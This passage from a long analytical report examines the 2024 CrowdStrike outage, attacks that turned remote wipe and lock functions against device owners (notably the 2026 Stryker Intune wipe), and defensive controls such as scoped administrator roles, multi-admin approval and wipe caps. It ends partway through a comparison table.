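The outage revived an old argument about relying on a few suppliers. In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that because the world depended on Microsoft's software, a single flaw could disable a large share of the world's computers at once. They wanted governments to encourage more variety in software. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft published the paper, but that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

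The July 2024 outage supports the argument. CrowdStrike held 17.7% of the endpoint security market, according to Swalwell, and fewer than one in a hundred Windows computers failed. Yet Parametrix found that the outage affected a quarter of the companies it studied, including every airline. A supplier with a modest market share can therefore be a common point of failure for a whole industry. Representative Bennie Thompson drew the same conclusion as Geer and asked for more diversity among vendors.

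Using more than one security supplier also has drawbacks. An airline that put one security product on half its check-in desks and a competitor's on the rest could probably have kept some desks open during the outage. But its staff would have to learn two consoles, and attackers could reach it through either supplier.

The counterargument is that fast central updates prevent more harm than they cause. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. NotPetya used the same flaw a month later. In 2026, attackers were exploiting N-central while many of its servers still lacked the available patch. Meyers made a similar argument about detection rules, warning that customers who delay them go without the latest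 threat information.

This is strong evidence against leaving computers unpatched for weeks, but little evidence against a delay of two hours. The faulty CrowdStrike file was meant to collect data on possible new methods of attack, not to fix a known weakness, so few customers are likely to have needed it that night.

CrowdStrike said its process had worked for a decade without a comparable incident. If, as a rough estimate, immediate release crashes 8.5 million computers once every ten years, the average is 850,000 a year. The staged rollout described above would prevent about 99% of those crashes, or roughly 840,000 a year, but most computers would receive each new rule two hours later. If a successful attack does as much harm as a crash, immediate release is better only if the delay would let attackers disable more than 840,000 computers a year. If an attack is 100 times worse, the threshold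 falls to 8,400.

No one seems to have published a count of attacks that a rule would have stopped if it had arrived two hours sooner. The higher threshold looks very unlikely to be met, but the lower one is harder to rule out for a company with CrowdStrike's reach. The sensible compromise is to stage routine updates over hours and emergency ones over minutes. Staging would give the supplier time to catch an obvious mistake, though it would not reduce an industry's dependence on a single supplier.

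### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike now treats detection rules as code. By September 2024, it was testing them on its own computers before releasing them in stages. Customers can choose to receive new rules early, at the normal time, after a further delay or not at all. Meyers said that CrowdStrike cannot override their choice, even for an urgent threat. In 2025, the company described a sensor that restarts in a safe mode when it detects repeated crashes, which addresses the loop that trapped many machines in 2024.

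Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 and promised to let their products do more outside the kernel, according to Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024). In June 2025, it announced a private preview of a Windows platform for this purpose, on which a faulty product should stop without taking down the computer. The preview did not require security companies to move their products out of the kernel, and CrowdStrike had written in 2024 that "significant work remains" before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver. Microsoft also began requiring the antivirus companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results.

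In 2025, Microsoft introduced quick machine recovery in Windows 11 for computers that cannot start. After repeated failed starts, the computer opens a separate recovery system, connects to the internet and checks Microsoft's update service for a repair. This could have spared many organizations from visiting each machine in 2024. The feature works only if the computer has a network connection and Microsoft has already diagnosed the fault. It also adds another central channel, which can change a computer while its usual security software is not running. Microsoft turned the feature on by default for home users and let administrators decide for managed business computers.

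## Remote wipe and device lock turned against their owners, 2012–2026

CrowdStrike's faulty update stopped computers by accident, but remote wipe and remote lock are designed to stop them. Nearly every modern phone and many laptops come with both commands, which protect the data on a lost device. An intruder who can issue them can shut the owner out instead. The first well-known victims were individuals who had a few devices each disabled, whereas Stryker had tens of thousands disabled in 2026.

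### How a device erases or locks itself

A modern phone encrypts its data with keys stored in its own hardware. When it receives a wipe command, it destroys those keys within seconds, then restarts with its factory settings. The encrypted data may remain in storage for a while, but nobody can read it, including the owner. Computers vary more, and a wiped laptop may still hold recoverable files if its disk was not encrypted.

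A remote lock leaves the data on the device. The device shows a locked screen, often with a message from the owner, and requires a code to unlock. An administrator or owner can undo a lock if they still control the account that issued it. After a wipe, they have to rely on backups.

Remote wipe suits attackers because they don't need their own wiper malware, which the KA-SAT attackers used. The device carries out the command at once, and security software seldom raises an alarm because there may be no malicious file to find.

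An offline device receives its queued commands only when it reconnects, so an organization that notices an attack early can save some devices by keeping them offline until it has cancelled the pending wipes.

For individuals, an Apple or Google account takes the place of the admin console. Anyone signed in to Apple's Find My or Google's Find Hub can locate, lock or erase the devices linked to the account. Apple has long let people open Find My on the web with only a password, even on accounts that otherwise require a second factor. This helps people who have lost their only trusted device, but it makes a stolen password more dangerous.

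### Individual victims

On 3 August 2012, attackers erased the iPhone, iPad and MacBook of Mat Honan, a writer at *Wired*, within about five minutes. They had talked Apple's telephone support into giving them access to his iCloud account. Honan later wrote in *Wired* that one of the attackers told him they wanted his three-letter Twitter name. They wiped his devices to keep him from getting back into his accounts while they used the name. He had no backup of the laptop, which held the photographs of his daughter's first year, and paid a data-recovery company to retrieve what it could from the drive.

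In May 2014, owners of iPhones and iPads, most of them in Australia, found their devices locked. A message on the screen said that "Oleg Pliss" had hacked them and demanded about $100. Apple said that nobody had breached iCloud, so the attackers had probably tried passwords stolen from other websites. Owners who had set a passcode could unlock the device with it, because a remote lock could not replace an existing code. Those without a passcode had to erase the device and restore it from a backup, if they had one. The next month, Russian police announced the arrest of two suspects in similar attacks.

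In September 2017, extortionists used Find My to lock Macs remotely and asked their owners for bitcoin. Locking a Mac this way sets a new code that the user must enter before the computer starts, so the owners could not unlock their Macs with their usual passwords.

In November 2025, the South Korean security company Genians described a more elaborate use of remote wipe. It attributed the attacks to Konni, a group that researchers associate with North Korea. The attackers first infected victims' computers and stole their Google passwords. They then used Find Hub to check where the victim's phone was, and reset it when the victim seemed to be away from the computer. KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, was still open on the infected computer, and the attackers used the victim's account to send malware to the victim's contacts. One victim was a counsellor who worked with young North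 Korean defectors, and the attackers disguised the malware as a stress-relief program.

The reset silenced notifications that might have warned the victim, and friends who called to ask about the strange file could not get through. According to Genians, the attackers sent the reset command several times, which kept the phones out of use for longer. Google said that the attackers had not exploited any flaw in Android or Find Hub, and advised users to turn on two-step verification or passkeys.

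Honan's attackers and Konni both used the wipe to delay their victims while they pursued another goal, and gained little from destroying the data itself. The extortionists wanted money, so a lock they could offer to remove was more useful to them than a wipe.

### Pupils' tablets in Singapore, 2024

On 4 August 2024, an intruder broke into the systems of Mobile Guardian, whose software lets schools control pupils' tablets and laptops. Singapore's education ministry said the intruder had remotely wiped the devices of about 13,000 pupils at 26 secondary schools. Mobile Guardian said the incident also affected customers in North America and Europe, where devices were removed from the schools' control and a small percentage of them were wiped.

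The intruder entered through the vendor, not through any mistake the schools had made with their own accounts, so one intrusion reached otherwise unrelated schools that used the software. Teachers and technicians had to help pupils set up their devices again. Pupils who had saved notes only on an iPad lost them, but Chromebook users could usually sign in again and continue because a Chromebook stores most documents online.

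TechCrunch reported that a student had warned the ministry in May about a flaw that let any logged-in user gain the highest administrator rights. The ministry answered that the vendor had repaired this flaw and that an independent tester had confirmed the repair in June. If so, the August intruder must have got in another way. The ministry removed Mobile Guardian from all pupils' devices, which protected them from a second wipe but left schools without the controls they had installed it for.

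### Ivanti, 2026: servers taken over, no reported wipes

In late January 2026, the American company Ivanti disclosed two flaws in Endpoint Manager Mobile, a product that organizations run on their own servers to manage staff phones. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, which let an outsider run commands on the server without logging in.

The European Commission found signs of an attack on its phone-management system on 30 January. It said the intruders might have obtained some staff members' names and mobile numbers, but that it had cleaned the system within nine hours and found no compromised phones. The Dutch data protection authority also reported a breach. Valtori, the Finnish state's IT provider, said the attackers might have obtained the work contact details of up to 50,000 people.

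None of these organizations reported that anyone had wiped or locked a phone. An attacker who controlled such a server could presumably have done so, because these servers are designed to send those commands. The intruders seem to have wanted information, as did those who exploited an earlier flaw in the same product to attack Norwegian ministries in 2023. Erasing officials' phones would have revealed the intrusion immediately.

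### Stryker, 11 March 2026

Stryker, a Michigan company with about 56,000 employees, makes hospital beds, defibrillators, surgical robots and artificial joints. On 11 March 2026, staff around the world found that their laptops and phones had been erased or no longer worked. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the company sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, its largest base outside the United States, and that its American headquarters had a recorded message about a "building emergency".

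The most detailed account of the attack comes from an unnamed source who spoke to BleepingComputer, as relayed by TechRadar. The source said the intruders took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account. They then used the new account to wipe the company's devices through Intune over a few hours. A separate anonymous source also told Krebs about a wipe command sent through Intune.

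It is unclear how the intruders created a Global Administrator account, because the Intune Administrator role is enough to wipe devices but doesn't normally allow someone to create such an account. Either the first account had wider rights than its description suggests, or the intruders took over something else in between. Push Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, writes that they logged in with Global Administrator credentials from the start, which would explain it. The new account would still have been useful, because it would have kept working if Stryker had changed the stolen account's password.

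The wipe had erased up to 95% of devices in some departments before defenders reacted, according to the IT firm ProArch, cited in IT Brew's *Experts point to increasing threat intelligence in light of Handala attacks* (2026). Stryker encouraged employees to turn off their company devices and keep them off its networks. Reddit users who said they worked there wrote that they had been told to remove Intune urgently. Both instructions made sense because more wipes might still have been queued.

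The intruders also erased employees' own phones. The *Irish Examiner*, cited by Krebs, quoted a worker as saying that everyone with Microsoft Outlook on a personal phone had lost the phone's contents. Outlook alone was probably not the reason, because Intune can manage a personal phone in a limited way that lets the employer delete only its own apps and data. To erase the whole phone, the employer generally needs full control of it, so these employees had probably enrolled their phones in the same way as company ones, perhaps without realizing what that permitted. Anyone who kept login codes in an app on the phone would have lost those too, along with their usual way into other accounts.

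### 80,000 devices or 200,000

Handala, the group that claimed the attack, said it had wiped more than 200,000 computers, servers and mobile devices. BleepingComputer's source put the number at almost 80,000. Stryker's public statements give no figure. The two claims can be compared with the size of the workforce:

80,000 ÷ 56,000 ≈ 1.4 devices per employee

200,000 ÷ 56,000 ≈ 3.6 devices per employee

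The lower figure, about 80,000, is the better estimate, though it depends on one anonymous source. It fits a company where most people have a laptop and many also have a phone, while the higher figure would require a great many servers, shared machines and personal devices. Handala also said it had shut offices in 79 countries, although Stryker's website listed employees in only 61. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that the group was known for exaggerating its successes, but that the Stryker attack made its other claims more believable.

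Handala's claim to have copied 50 terabytes of data before the wipe has even less support. BleepingComputer's source said investigators had found no evidence that any data had left the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* and other later articles still reported the theft as fact.

### From "no malware" to a malicious file

On the day of the attack, Stryker said it had no indication of ransomware or malware. It repeated this for several days, and on 15 March said there was "no evidence of malware deployed to our systems". Many reports said the intruders had used only Microsoft's own tools.

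Stryker corrected its account on 23 March. Its *A Message To Our Customers* (2026) says that the investigation had since found a malicious file, which the intruders had used to run commands and hide their activity, but which could not spread by itself. The company had previously said that the attack was confined to its internal Microsoft environment, but its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing for investors on the same day, described disruption to its corporate network "including but not limited to" that environment.

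Stryker had hired Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team's letter of 20 March, *Stryker Corporation Partner and Customer Connections to the Stryker Environment* (2026), says that it had neutralized "suspected malicious binaries" and ways the intruders could have kept their access. The letter lists servers, workstations and Entra ID, the Microsoft service that manages Stryker's accounts, among the affected systems. Intune mainly manages laptops and phones, so the damage to servers suggests that the intruders did more than send wipe commands.

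Intune's built-in command still seems to have erased the devices, since nobody has published evidence that the malicious file did it. The US Justice Department called the incident a "destructive malware attack" but did not explain the phrase in its announcement. The correction matters more for detection, because if the intruders put the file on Stryker's systems well before the wipe, security software had a chance to notice them first. Without a published timeline, it's hard to say how good that chance was.

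### How the intruders may have got in

Vectra AI's *What the Stryker Incident Reveals About Handala’s Attack Playbook* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed how the intruders got in. No official account seems to have settled this by December 2026, but researchers have suggested several explanations.

According to Fixed Intel, Alon Gal of the security firm Hudson Rock found credentials for Stryker's administrator accounts and device-management services in data stolen by infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords and similar information from infected computers. NHIMG, a site about the security of machine and AI accounts, reports that another firm, Outpost24, counted 278 stolen Stryker credentials, 138 of them linked to 2026. Usable logins may therefore have been for sale. These findings do not show that the attackers bought them, and large companies' credentials often appear in such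 data.

A stolen password alone would probably not have been enough if the administrator's account also required a second factor. NHIMG describes another possibility, a fake login page that forwards everything the victim types to the real page and keeps the resulting session token. An infostealer can also copy session tokens, so the two explanations overlap.

Alternatively, the attackers may have guessed a password. NHIMG says that the security company Check Point recorded hundreds of attempts by Handala to log in to Stryker's VPN. Push Security says that the group habitually makes such attempts but does not connect them to Stryker, and this account seems safer to rely on. Gal said that Handala was not sophisticated. Even if he is right, the attack shows that an intruder needs little skill after obtaining a powerful administrator's account.

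### Attribution to Iran

Handala said it attacked Stryker in retaliation for a missile strike on 28 February that killed at least 175 people, most of them children, at an Iranian school. On the day of the Stryker attack, the *New York Times* reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. Handala also called Stryker a "Zionist-rooted corporation", perhaps because Stryker bought the Israeli company OrthoSpace in 2019.

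Palo Alto Networks had already linked Handala to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security before the attack. The US government made the same connection on 19 March, when it seized four internet domains that it said the ministry used. The Justice Department said the ministry had used one of them to claim credit for the attack on Stryker. The National (2026) reports that the government's court documents describe an investigation going back to 2022 and confirm that Handala was responsible.

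The attribution is fairly strong, even though the affidavit presents only one side's evidence and has not been tested at trial. The group claimed the attack, its logo appeared on the company's login pages, and private researchers had independently reached the same view of its sponsor. The seizure did little to stop the group, whose website was back the next day, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026).

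### Orders, factories and operations

The attack disrupted Stryker's order processing, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals could not place electronic orders, so sales representatives took orders by hand where they could. Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Patients who needed custom-made implants were among the worst affected. Hospitals had to reschedule some operations planned for the week of 16 March because Stryker could not deliver the implants in time. Hospitals cannot keep spares of these implants, as they can with standard screws and plates, because each one is designed for a single patient.

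Reports differ on how the attack affected emergency care. Stryker's LIFENET system lets paramedics send a patient's heart readings to a hospital before the ambulance arrives. Stryker said on 12 March that LIFENET was working normally, but that some hospitals and software suppliers might have paused their connections to it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some hospitals were temporarily unable to connect. Rafati, in *FBI Seizes MOIS Leak Sites After Handala Attack Hit Hospitals*, reports a claim by US prosecutors that the attack disrupted emergency medical care in Maryland. These accounts are compatible if hospitals disconnected from a working system as a precaution. In that case, some of the harm came from the response to the attack, though the caution was understandable because Stryker did not know on 12 March how far the intruders had gone.

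Stryker rebuilt affected systems or restored them from backups made before the intrusion. It also brought in Microsoft to help repair the system that controlled its accounts. Until the repair was done, the company could not be sure that a command from one of its administrators was genuine. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Stryker returned to full operations on 1 April, three weeks after the attack.

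### The cost

On 9 April, Stryker told investors that the attack had materially affected its operations and first-quarter results but was not reasonably likely to materially affect its guidance for the year, according to MassDevice.

Stryker (2026) reported first-quarter sales of $6.0 billion, up 2.6% from a year earlier. MedTech Dive reported that sales had grown by about 10% or more in every quarter of 2025. Adjusted earnings per share fell 8.5% to $2.60. Sales in the Medical business fell 4.6%, the weakest result among Stryker's larger divisions. Chief executive Kevin Lobo said that the attack had affected each business differently, partly because they record revenue in different ways.

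Stryker has not said how much revenue it lost, but its own forecast allows a rough estimate. It expected organic sales, which exclude acquisitions, disposals and currency movements, to grow by 8.0% to 9.5% over the year. They grew by 2.4% in the first quarter. If they would otherwise have grown at the forecast rate, the shortfall on the previous year's $5,866 million was:

$5,866 million × (8.0% − 2.4%) ≈ $330 million

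$5,866 million × (9.5% − 2.4%) ≈ $420 million

Some of these sales were probably delayed, not lost. Stryker (2026) reported second-quarter sales of $6.6 billion, up 9.4%, with medical sales up 13.4% and adjusted earnings per share up 17.9%. But organic growth for the whole company was 9.0%, about what it had expected without any delayed purchases. If customers had moved $330 million of purchases into the second quarter, growth would have been nearer 14%. Either Stryker lost some of those sales for good, or its underlying business was weaker than it had forecast.

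The third quarter makes the attack's cost for the year even harder to isolate. In October, Stryker (2026) cut its forecast for organic growth to between 6.5% and 7.0%. The analyst Mike Matson blamed problems with a new business-management system and a slower market for orthopaedic products, according to AktienCheck's *Stryker Aktie* (2026). A shortfall of $330 million to $420 million would be 1.3% to 1.7% of the previous year's sales of about $25 billion, so the attack could still account for part of the weaker year, though Stryker has not attributed the forecast cut to it.

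### Systems the attack did not reach

Stryker said that all its products, including those connected to networks, remained safe to use because they did not depend on the corporate systems the intruders had entered. The Mako surgical robot does not connect to a network, and Stryker's representatives could carry surgical plans to it on a disc. Hospitals ran one version of Vocera, a communication system for nurses and doctors, on their own servers. Other services ran on Amazon's or Google's cloud, under separate arrangements.

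The main evidence comes from Stryker, which had strong commercial reasons to reassure hospitals. A letter from Unit 42 offers some support. Unit 42 found no sign of continuing access and called the intrusion contained, but it wrote the letter at Stryker's request and warned that its findings might change. Nine months later, no hospital seems to have publicly reported that the intruders reached a Stryker device on its premises, which is better evidence than the early assurances.

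Not every product was completely separate. Vocera Ease, which keeps patients' families informed, used Microsoft's Entra ID to check logins. Stryker said the attack did not affect this component. If the product had relied on the same Entra tenant as the corporate laptops, a hostile Global Administrator could have locked its users out without touching Amazon's cloud. To keep its products separate from its office systems, a company therefore has to separate the accounts as well as the servers.

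Stryker's medical devices ran on systems separate from the console that managed its office laptops. If the same console had controlled both, an intruder might have injured patients directly by sending commands to defibrillators or surgical equipment. The separation did not help patients who were waiting for implants, because the factories and warehouses still depended on the corporate network.

### Related attacks and a new lock command

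After the Stryker attack, CISA and Microsoft recommended multi-admin approval for wipes, among other controls. Pilling thought companies might consider it, but warned that the delay would tempt staff to look for ways around the approval requirement.

No other remote-wipe attack on Stryker's scale seems to have become public by December 2026, but attackers have used other central commands to cause damage. The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion* summarizes ESET's October 2026 description of an attack on a Ukrainian grain-logistics company in September 2025. A different group had entered the network two months earlier and handed its access to Sandworm, the GRU group. Sandworm then used a mechanism for running commands centrally to launch SDelete, a genuine Microsoft program for deleting files securely, across the network and erase data.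 ESET did not name the company or disclose the extent of the damage.

In October and November 2026, attackers changed the temperature settings of supermarket refrigerators exposed to the internet, setting some as high as 50°C, and shops had to throw away food. The first wave affected 700 sites in France, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and French authorities blamed Iranian groups. The second reached supermarkets in at least nine other countries. Like the intruder who disabled cars in Austin in 2010, the attackers used a function that worked as its makers intended, so they did not have to break the refrigerators. Resetting the temperature was easier for owners than replacing the stock.

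Microsoft has since begun testing a less destructive command for stolen Windows computers. Cybernews' *Microsoft’s remote lock feature isn’t the kill switch you hoped for* explains that the command signs out every user and hides the login options, but erases nothing. Only an administrator can unlock the computer. Someone who has the computer can still start it from a recovery system or a USB drive, so the data is safe only if the disk is encrypted.

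Rasa Jurgutytė, a researcher at Cybernews, warned that an intruder with the right permissions could lock 300 laptops at once, or only those of senior executives. This would be disruptive but much easier to repair than a wipe, because the company could unlock the laptops with their files intact once it had removed the intruder and regained an administrator account. A company that used the lock for most lost computers could also restrict the wipe command to very few people. An intruder who took over an ordinary support account could then disable the company's computers temporarily but not erase them.

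## Isolating and hardening management systems

On 18 March 2026, a week after the attack on Stryker, CISA published an alert that recommended narrower administrator roles, phishing-resistant login and multi-admin approval. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to it. The alert mainly concerns Intune, but CISA said the same principles apply to other endpoint management software.

All three measures act before a command leaves the console. None of them limits how many devices an administrator can wipe in an hour or protects a device once a valid command arrives. An organization needs those two safeguards as well, because any of the three measures can fail.

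### Who can reach the console

The attackers who exploited Kaseya's VSA needed no password, only a server they could reach over the internet. In June 2023, CISA issued a binding directive about this kind of exposure, covering the administration pages of equipment such as routers, firewalls and VPN gateways. It gave federal civilian agencies 14 days after discovering an exposed page to take it off the public internet or put it behind a separate system that checks each user. Censys, a company that scans the internet, examined more than 50 of these agencies and their sub-units that month and found hundreds of devices the directive covered.

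Administrators reach a cloud console through a public website, so they can't hide it this way, but they can restrict which computers may sign in. *Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026) recommends accepting administrator sign-ins only from computers that meet the organization's security policy and connect from its own network addresses.

An intruder who controls an administrator's computer can use whatever the administrator has open. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against "browse-up" administration, which means managing an important system from a less trustworthy device. If an administrator reads email and manages the fleet on the same laptop, one malicious attachment may give an intruder access to a console that is already logged in. Perez advises using separate workstations with no email or general web browsing, and at least two for each critical task in case one fails.

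In September 2024, Microsoft said that, to isolate its own systems, it had deployed more than 15,000 locked-down computers for production work in three months, and had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications. Russian intruders had recently reached the company's corporate email through an old test tenant, where they guessed the password of an account that had no second login factor. Microsoft's figures don't measure how many intrusions these changes prevented.

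Microsoft began requiring a second factor at the Intune admin console in October 2024, although customers could postpone the change. The intruders at Stryker therefore probably got past a second factor, perhaps by stealing a session token. Hardware keys do not stop malware from copying a token, but separate workstations make a malware infection less likely, so the two measures work better together.

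Organizations can also limit powerful roles to the times when someone needs them. With Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, an administrator activates a role for a set period and then loses it automatically. Perez recommends a maximum of four hours for Intune Administrators and one hour for Global Administrators. An Intune Administrator who activates the role once a week would hold it for at most 4 of the week's 168 hours, or about 2.4% of the time.

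An intruder who steals a session outside those hours gets much less. But Perez lets Intune Administrators activate their own role after giving a reason and a second factor, so an intruder who controls both the account and the factor can activate it too. Four hours would also have been long enough for most or all of the wiping at Stryker. Perez's rule for Global Administrators is stronger because another person has to approve each activation.

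### What one account can order

Most administrators never need to erase a device. Perez suggests separate roles for managing policies, managing apps and running the help desk, none of which can wipe, delete or retire a device. Retiring a device removes the organization's data and its control over the device. The help desk could still lock a lost laptop. *Best Practices* (2026) from Health-ISAC, a body through which health organizations share threat information, also advises removing bulk wipe from everyday roles.

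A role can also be limited to part of the fleet. If a company divides 80,000 devices equally among eight regions, an intruder with one regional administrator's account can reach 10,000 of them. WWT's *How the "Stryker" Intune Wipe Incident Highlights a Critical Gap* argues that Workspace ONE, a competitor to Intune, makes this easier because it arranges devices in a hierarchy and assigns each administrator to one point in it. WWT, an IT reseller, acknowledges that an administrator near the top can still reach most of the fleet. In either product, dividing the fleet protects the organization only if very few people hold roles that cover more than one part.

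Applications need the same scrutiny, as the stolen ConnectWise credential showed. An application with permission to manage Intune may be able to wipe devices without anyone signing in. Perez advises organizations to list these applications, delete any that nobody can explain, and replace the credentials for the rest every 90 days.

### How multi-admin approval works

In Intune, an administrator who requests a protected change has to give a reason, and an administrator from a designated approver group then accepts or rejects the request. If the approver accepts it, the first administrator has to return and complete the change. A request expires after three days without further action, according to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*.

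The rule can cover wiping, retiring and deleting devices, as well as changes to apps, Windows scripts, security policies, administrator roles and the approval rules themselves. Organizations need this broad coverage because an intruder who can't order a wipe may be able to send a script that deletes the same files. Reinhard (2026) advises protecting every type of change that Intune allows in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*.

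The rule does not cover some destructive actions. In March 2026, a customer complained to Microsoft that Autopilot Reset, which clears a Windows computer for its next user, was not covered, and that a bulk reset could do as much damage as a bulk wipe. Microsoft's list of protected device actions still contains only wipe, retire and delete.

Intune does not require a second approver by default. Microsoft describes the feature as opt-in for each type of change. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) recommended it a year before the Stryker attack. Petri's *Microsoft Intune Update Brings Smarter Controls and Multi-Admin Workflows* shows that Microsoft had since extended the feature to wipes. Stryker does not seem to have said whether it had turned the feature on.

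Approval also had a large gap until June 2026, because an intruder who stole an application's own credential could send commands through Intune's programming interface without a second approver. Microsoft had said in March that the rule applied to both the console and the programming interface, but it applied to the interface only when a signed-in administrator sent the command.

Microsoft closed this gap in late June, and applications cannot approve requests. But an organization can exempt an application from approval if a second administrator agrees. Reinhard points out in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* (2026) that every exempt application can bypass approval and needs as much protection as an administrator's account.

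### Whether an intruder can approve their own orders

McMurry (2026), who works in the security industry, argues that multi-admin approval slows intruders but does not stop them. He says an intruder with Global Administrator rights can create a second account, make it an approver and approve their own requests within minutes. Reinhard agrees, and adds that such an intruder could change the approval rules.

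Microsoft's documentation contradicts Reinhard on the approval rules. It states that a different administrator must approve changes even when a Global Administrator submits them, and that changes to the approval rules also need approval. Patch My PC, whose software updates applications through Intune, tells its customers the same.

An organization that protects its administrator roles too early can create a deadlock, in which it needs approval to make the changes that would allow anyone to approve. Microsoft's documented remedy is to delete the rule that protects roles, but this could fail if deletion always requires an approver. Microsoft does not explain how the remedy fits with the approval requirement, so an organization should test whether one administrator can delete a rule alone.

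McMurry's main point about creating a second approver seems correct. Approvers belong to a security group in Entra ID, but the approval rules cover changes in Intune, so a Global Administrator can create an account and add it to the group without triggering those rules. Under Microsoft's general rules for these roles, an Intune Administrator can also change the membership of ordinary security groups, so an intruder with that lesser role and a second stolen account might be able to add that account to the group. Microsoft offers a protected type of group that only a few senior roles can change, and Reinhard recommends it for approvers.

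Reinhard also writes that requiring approval for wipes would have stopped the Stryker attack. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that approval gives no protection against a hijacked Global Administrator account, which Stryker's intruders had. The law firm Alston & Bird writes more cautiously that approval addresses some of the activity in the attack.

Approval would at least have made the attack slower and easier to notice. The intruders would have had to find the approver group, add an account to it and process their own requests, and several of those steps leave log entries. Those entries help only if someone is watching for them, so an alert about any new member of the approver group is almost as important as the approval rule. A stronger design would have someone outside the tenant make the second decision, much as Britain's smart meter system involves two organizations.

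### A cap on wipes

HubSite 365's *Microsoft 365 Breach Wipes 80K Devices* says the intruders at Stryker erased about 80,000 devices in about three hours. It is a summary of a video, and therefore a weak source for the exact time, but TechRadar's *Secure your Microsoft system or suffer the same fate as Stryker* also says the wiping took only a few hours. At that speed, the average rate was:

80,000 ÷ (3 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 7.4 devices a second

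If Intune had accepted no more than 500 wipes an hour, the loss over the same three hours would have been:

500 × 3 = 1,500 devices, or 1.9% of 80,000

Even a cap of 500 wipes an hour is more than normal work requires. A company that replaces its 80,000 devices every four years and wipes each old one would do 20,000 wipes a year, or about 10 an hour over 250 eight-hour working days. A cap of 40 an hour would still allow for busy days, and it would limit an intruder to 120 devices in three hours.

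An hourly cap works less well if nobody is watching. A cap of 500 wipes an hour would still allow 30,000 between six o'clock on a Friday evening and six on Monday morning. A cap that stops all further wipes until someone reviews them avoids this problem.

Workspace ONE has such a cap. Omnissa's *Wipe Protection* (2026) gives 10 devices in 20 minutes as an example limit. Once administrators or automated rules exceed the limit, the system holds further wipes and deletions until chosen administrators, notified by email, accept or reject each one. The feature is older than the Stryker attack, since VMware's *Wipe Protection* describes it and dates from when VMware owned the product. Microsoft's March guidance on securing Intune does not recommend a similar cap.

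Omnissa's cap has the same weakness as approval. By default, several types of senior administrator can open the page for accepting held wipes, and an administrator with enough authority can reset the counter. An intruder with such an account could release the wipes, or perhaps raise the limit first. WWT recommends an immediate alert whenever anyone changes or disables the cap. Omnissa's product can also require a PIN before a destructive command, which would stop an intruder who has only a stolen session.

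A cap on wipes doesn't limit other ways of erasing data. At the Ukrainian grain company, Sandworm used central commands to run an ordinary deletion program, which would not have counted toward such a cap. Organizations would also need to limit how many computers can receive a new script at once, for example through a staged rollout.

A cap also lets the intruder choose which devices to erase. Losing 120 ordinary laptops would do little harm to a large manufacturer, but losing 120 computers that run production lines might stop several factories. A lower cap for critical computers, or a separate console for them, would reduce this risk.

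### Protection on the device itself

Device makers have good reason to make wipe commands hard for a thief to block, but this makes the damage worse after an attack on the console. Omnissa offers a Windows wipe that keeps trying until it succeeds, and warns that it can leave some computers unable to start.

Locking a device immediately and wiping it a day later would protect against both theft and malicious wipes. The lock would keep a thief out if the disk were encrypted, and the delay would give the organization time to cancel a malicious wipe. The owner could also stop the wipe with something a thief is unlikely to have, such as a hardware key kept at home, which would be a limited form of local refusal. CISA and Microsoft's guidance does not include such a delay, which would require changes to the devices as well as the console.

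The delay would have to run on the device. If the server held the order for a day, an intruder who controlled it could skip the wait. The device would also need to accept a cancellation from someone other than the holder of the hijacked administrator account, or the intruder could keep the order in place.

For modems and other simple devices, a protected copy of the original software may be more useful. NIST's 2018 guidelines recommend that computers protect their built-in software, detect damage to it and be able to restore a trustworthy version. If Viasat's modems had kept a small recovery program in memory that AcidRain could not overwrite, many could probably have restarted and downloaded their software again.

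The recovery program would itself need careful protection, since whoever controlled it could install software on every modem. It would also add cost to a cheap device, though that cost looks more reasonable compared with the price of shipping tens of thousands of replacements.

### Getting back in

After a mass wipe, the people who would repair the damage may have lost their own laptops and the phones that hold their login codes. Perez advises keeping at least one recovery workstation outside Intune, so that a fleet-wide wipe cannot reach it. He also recommends emergency administrator accounts whose hardware keys and written credentials stay in a safe. A password manager on an Intune-managed laptop would be the wrong place for the credentials.

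These precautions can conflict with the login rules. If the console accepts only computers that Intune has checked, it will reject a recovery workstation that Intune does not manage. Perez therefore exempts the emergency accounts from the usual login policy but still requires hardware keys for them. The exemption makes these accounts attractive to intruders, so any use of one should trigger an alarm.

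Approval rules complicate recovery too. An administrator can't approve their own request, so one person with one emergency account may be unable to change anything the rules protect. The organization needs a second person with a working account in the approver group, and both people should be able to reach the console without their usual devices. Perez recommends rehearsing the whole procedure at least once a year.

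Staff also need a way to contact one another during an attack, because an intruder who controls the company's accounts may be able to read or shut down its email and chat. A printed list of personal phone numbers and a messaging service outside the company's tenant would cost very little.

### How the measures would have changed five attacks

The table below lists inferences, not investigators' findings, about what would have happened if each organization had properly used one measure and the attackers had not changed their plan. "Likely prevented" means the main harm would probably not have occurred, and "reduced" includes a faster recovery. For SolarWinds and Kaseya, the measures apply to the customers' systems, not the vendors'.

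| Measure | SolarWinds, 2020 | Kaseya, 2021 | Viasat, 2022 | Twitter, 2020 | Stryker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate administration network and workstations | Reduced | Likely prevented | Reduced | Likely prevented | Possibly prevented |
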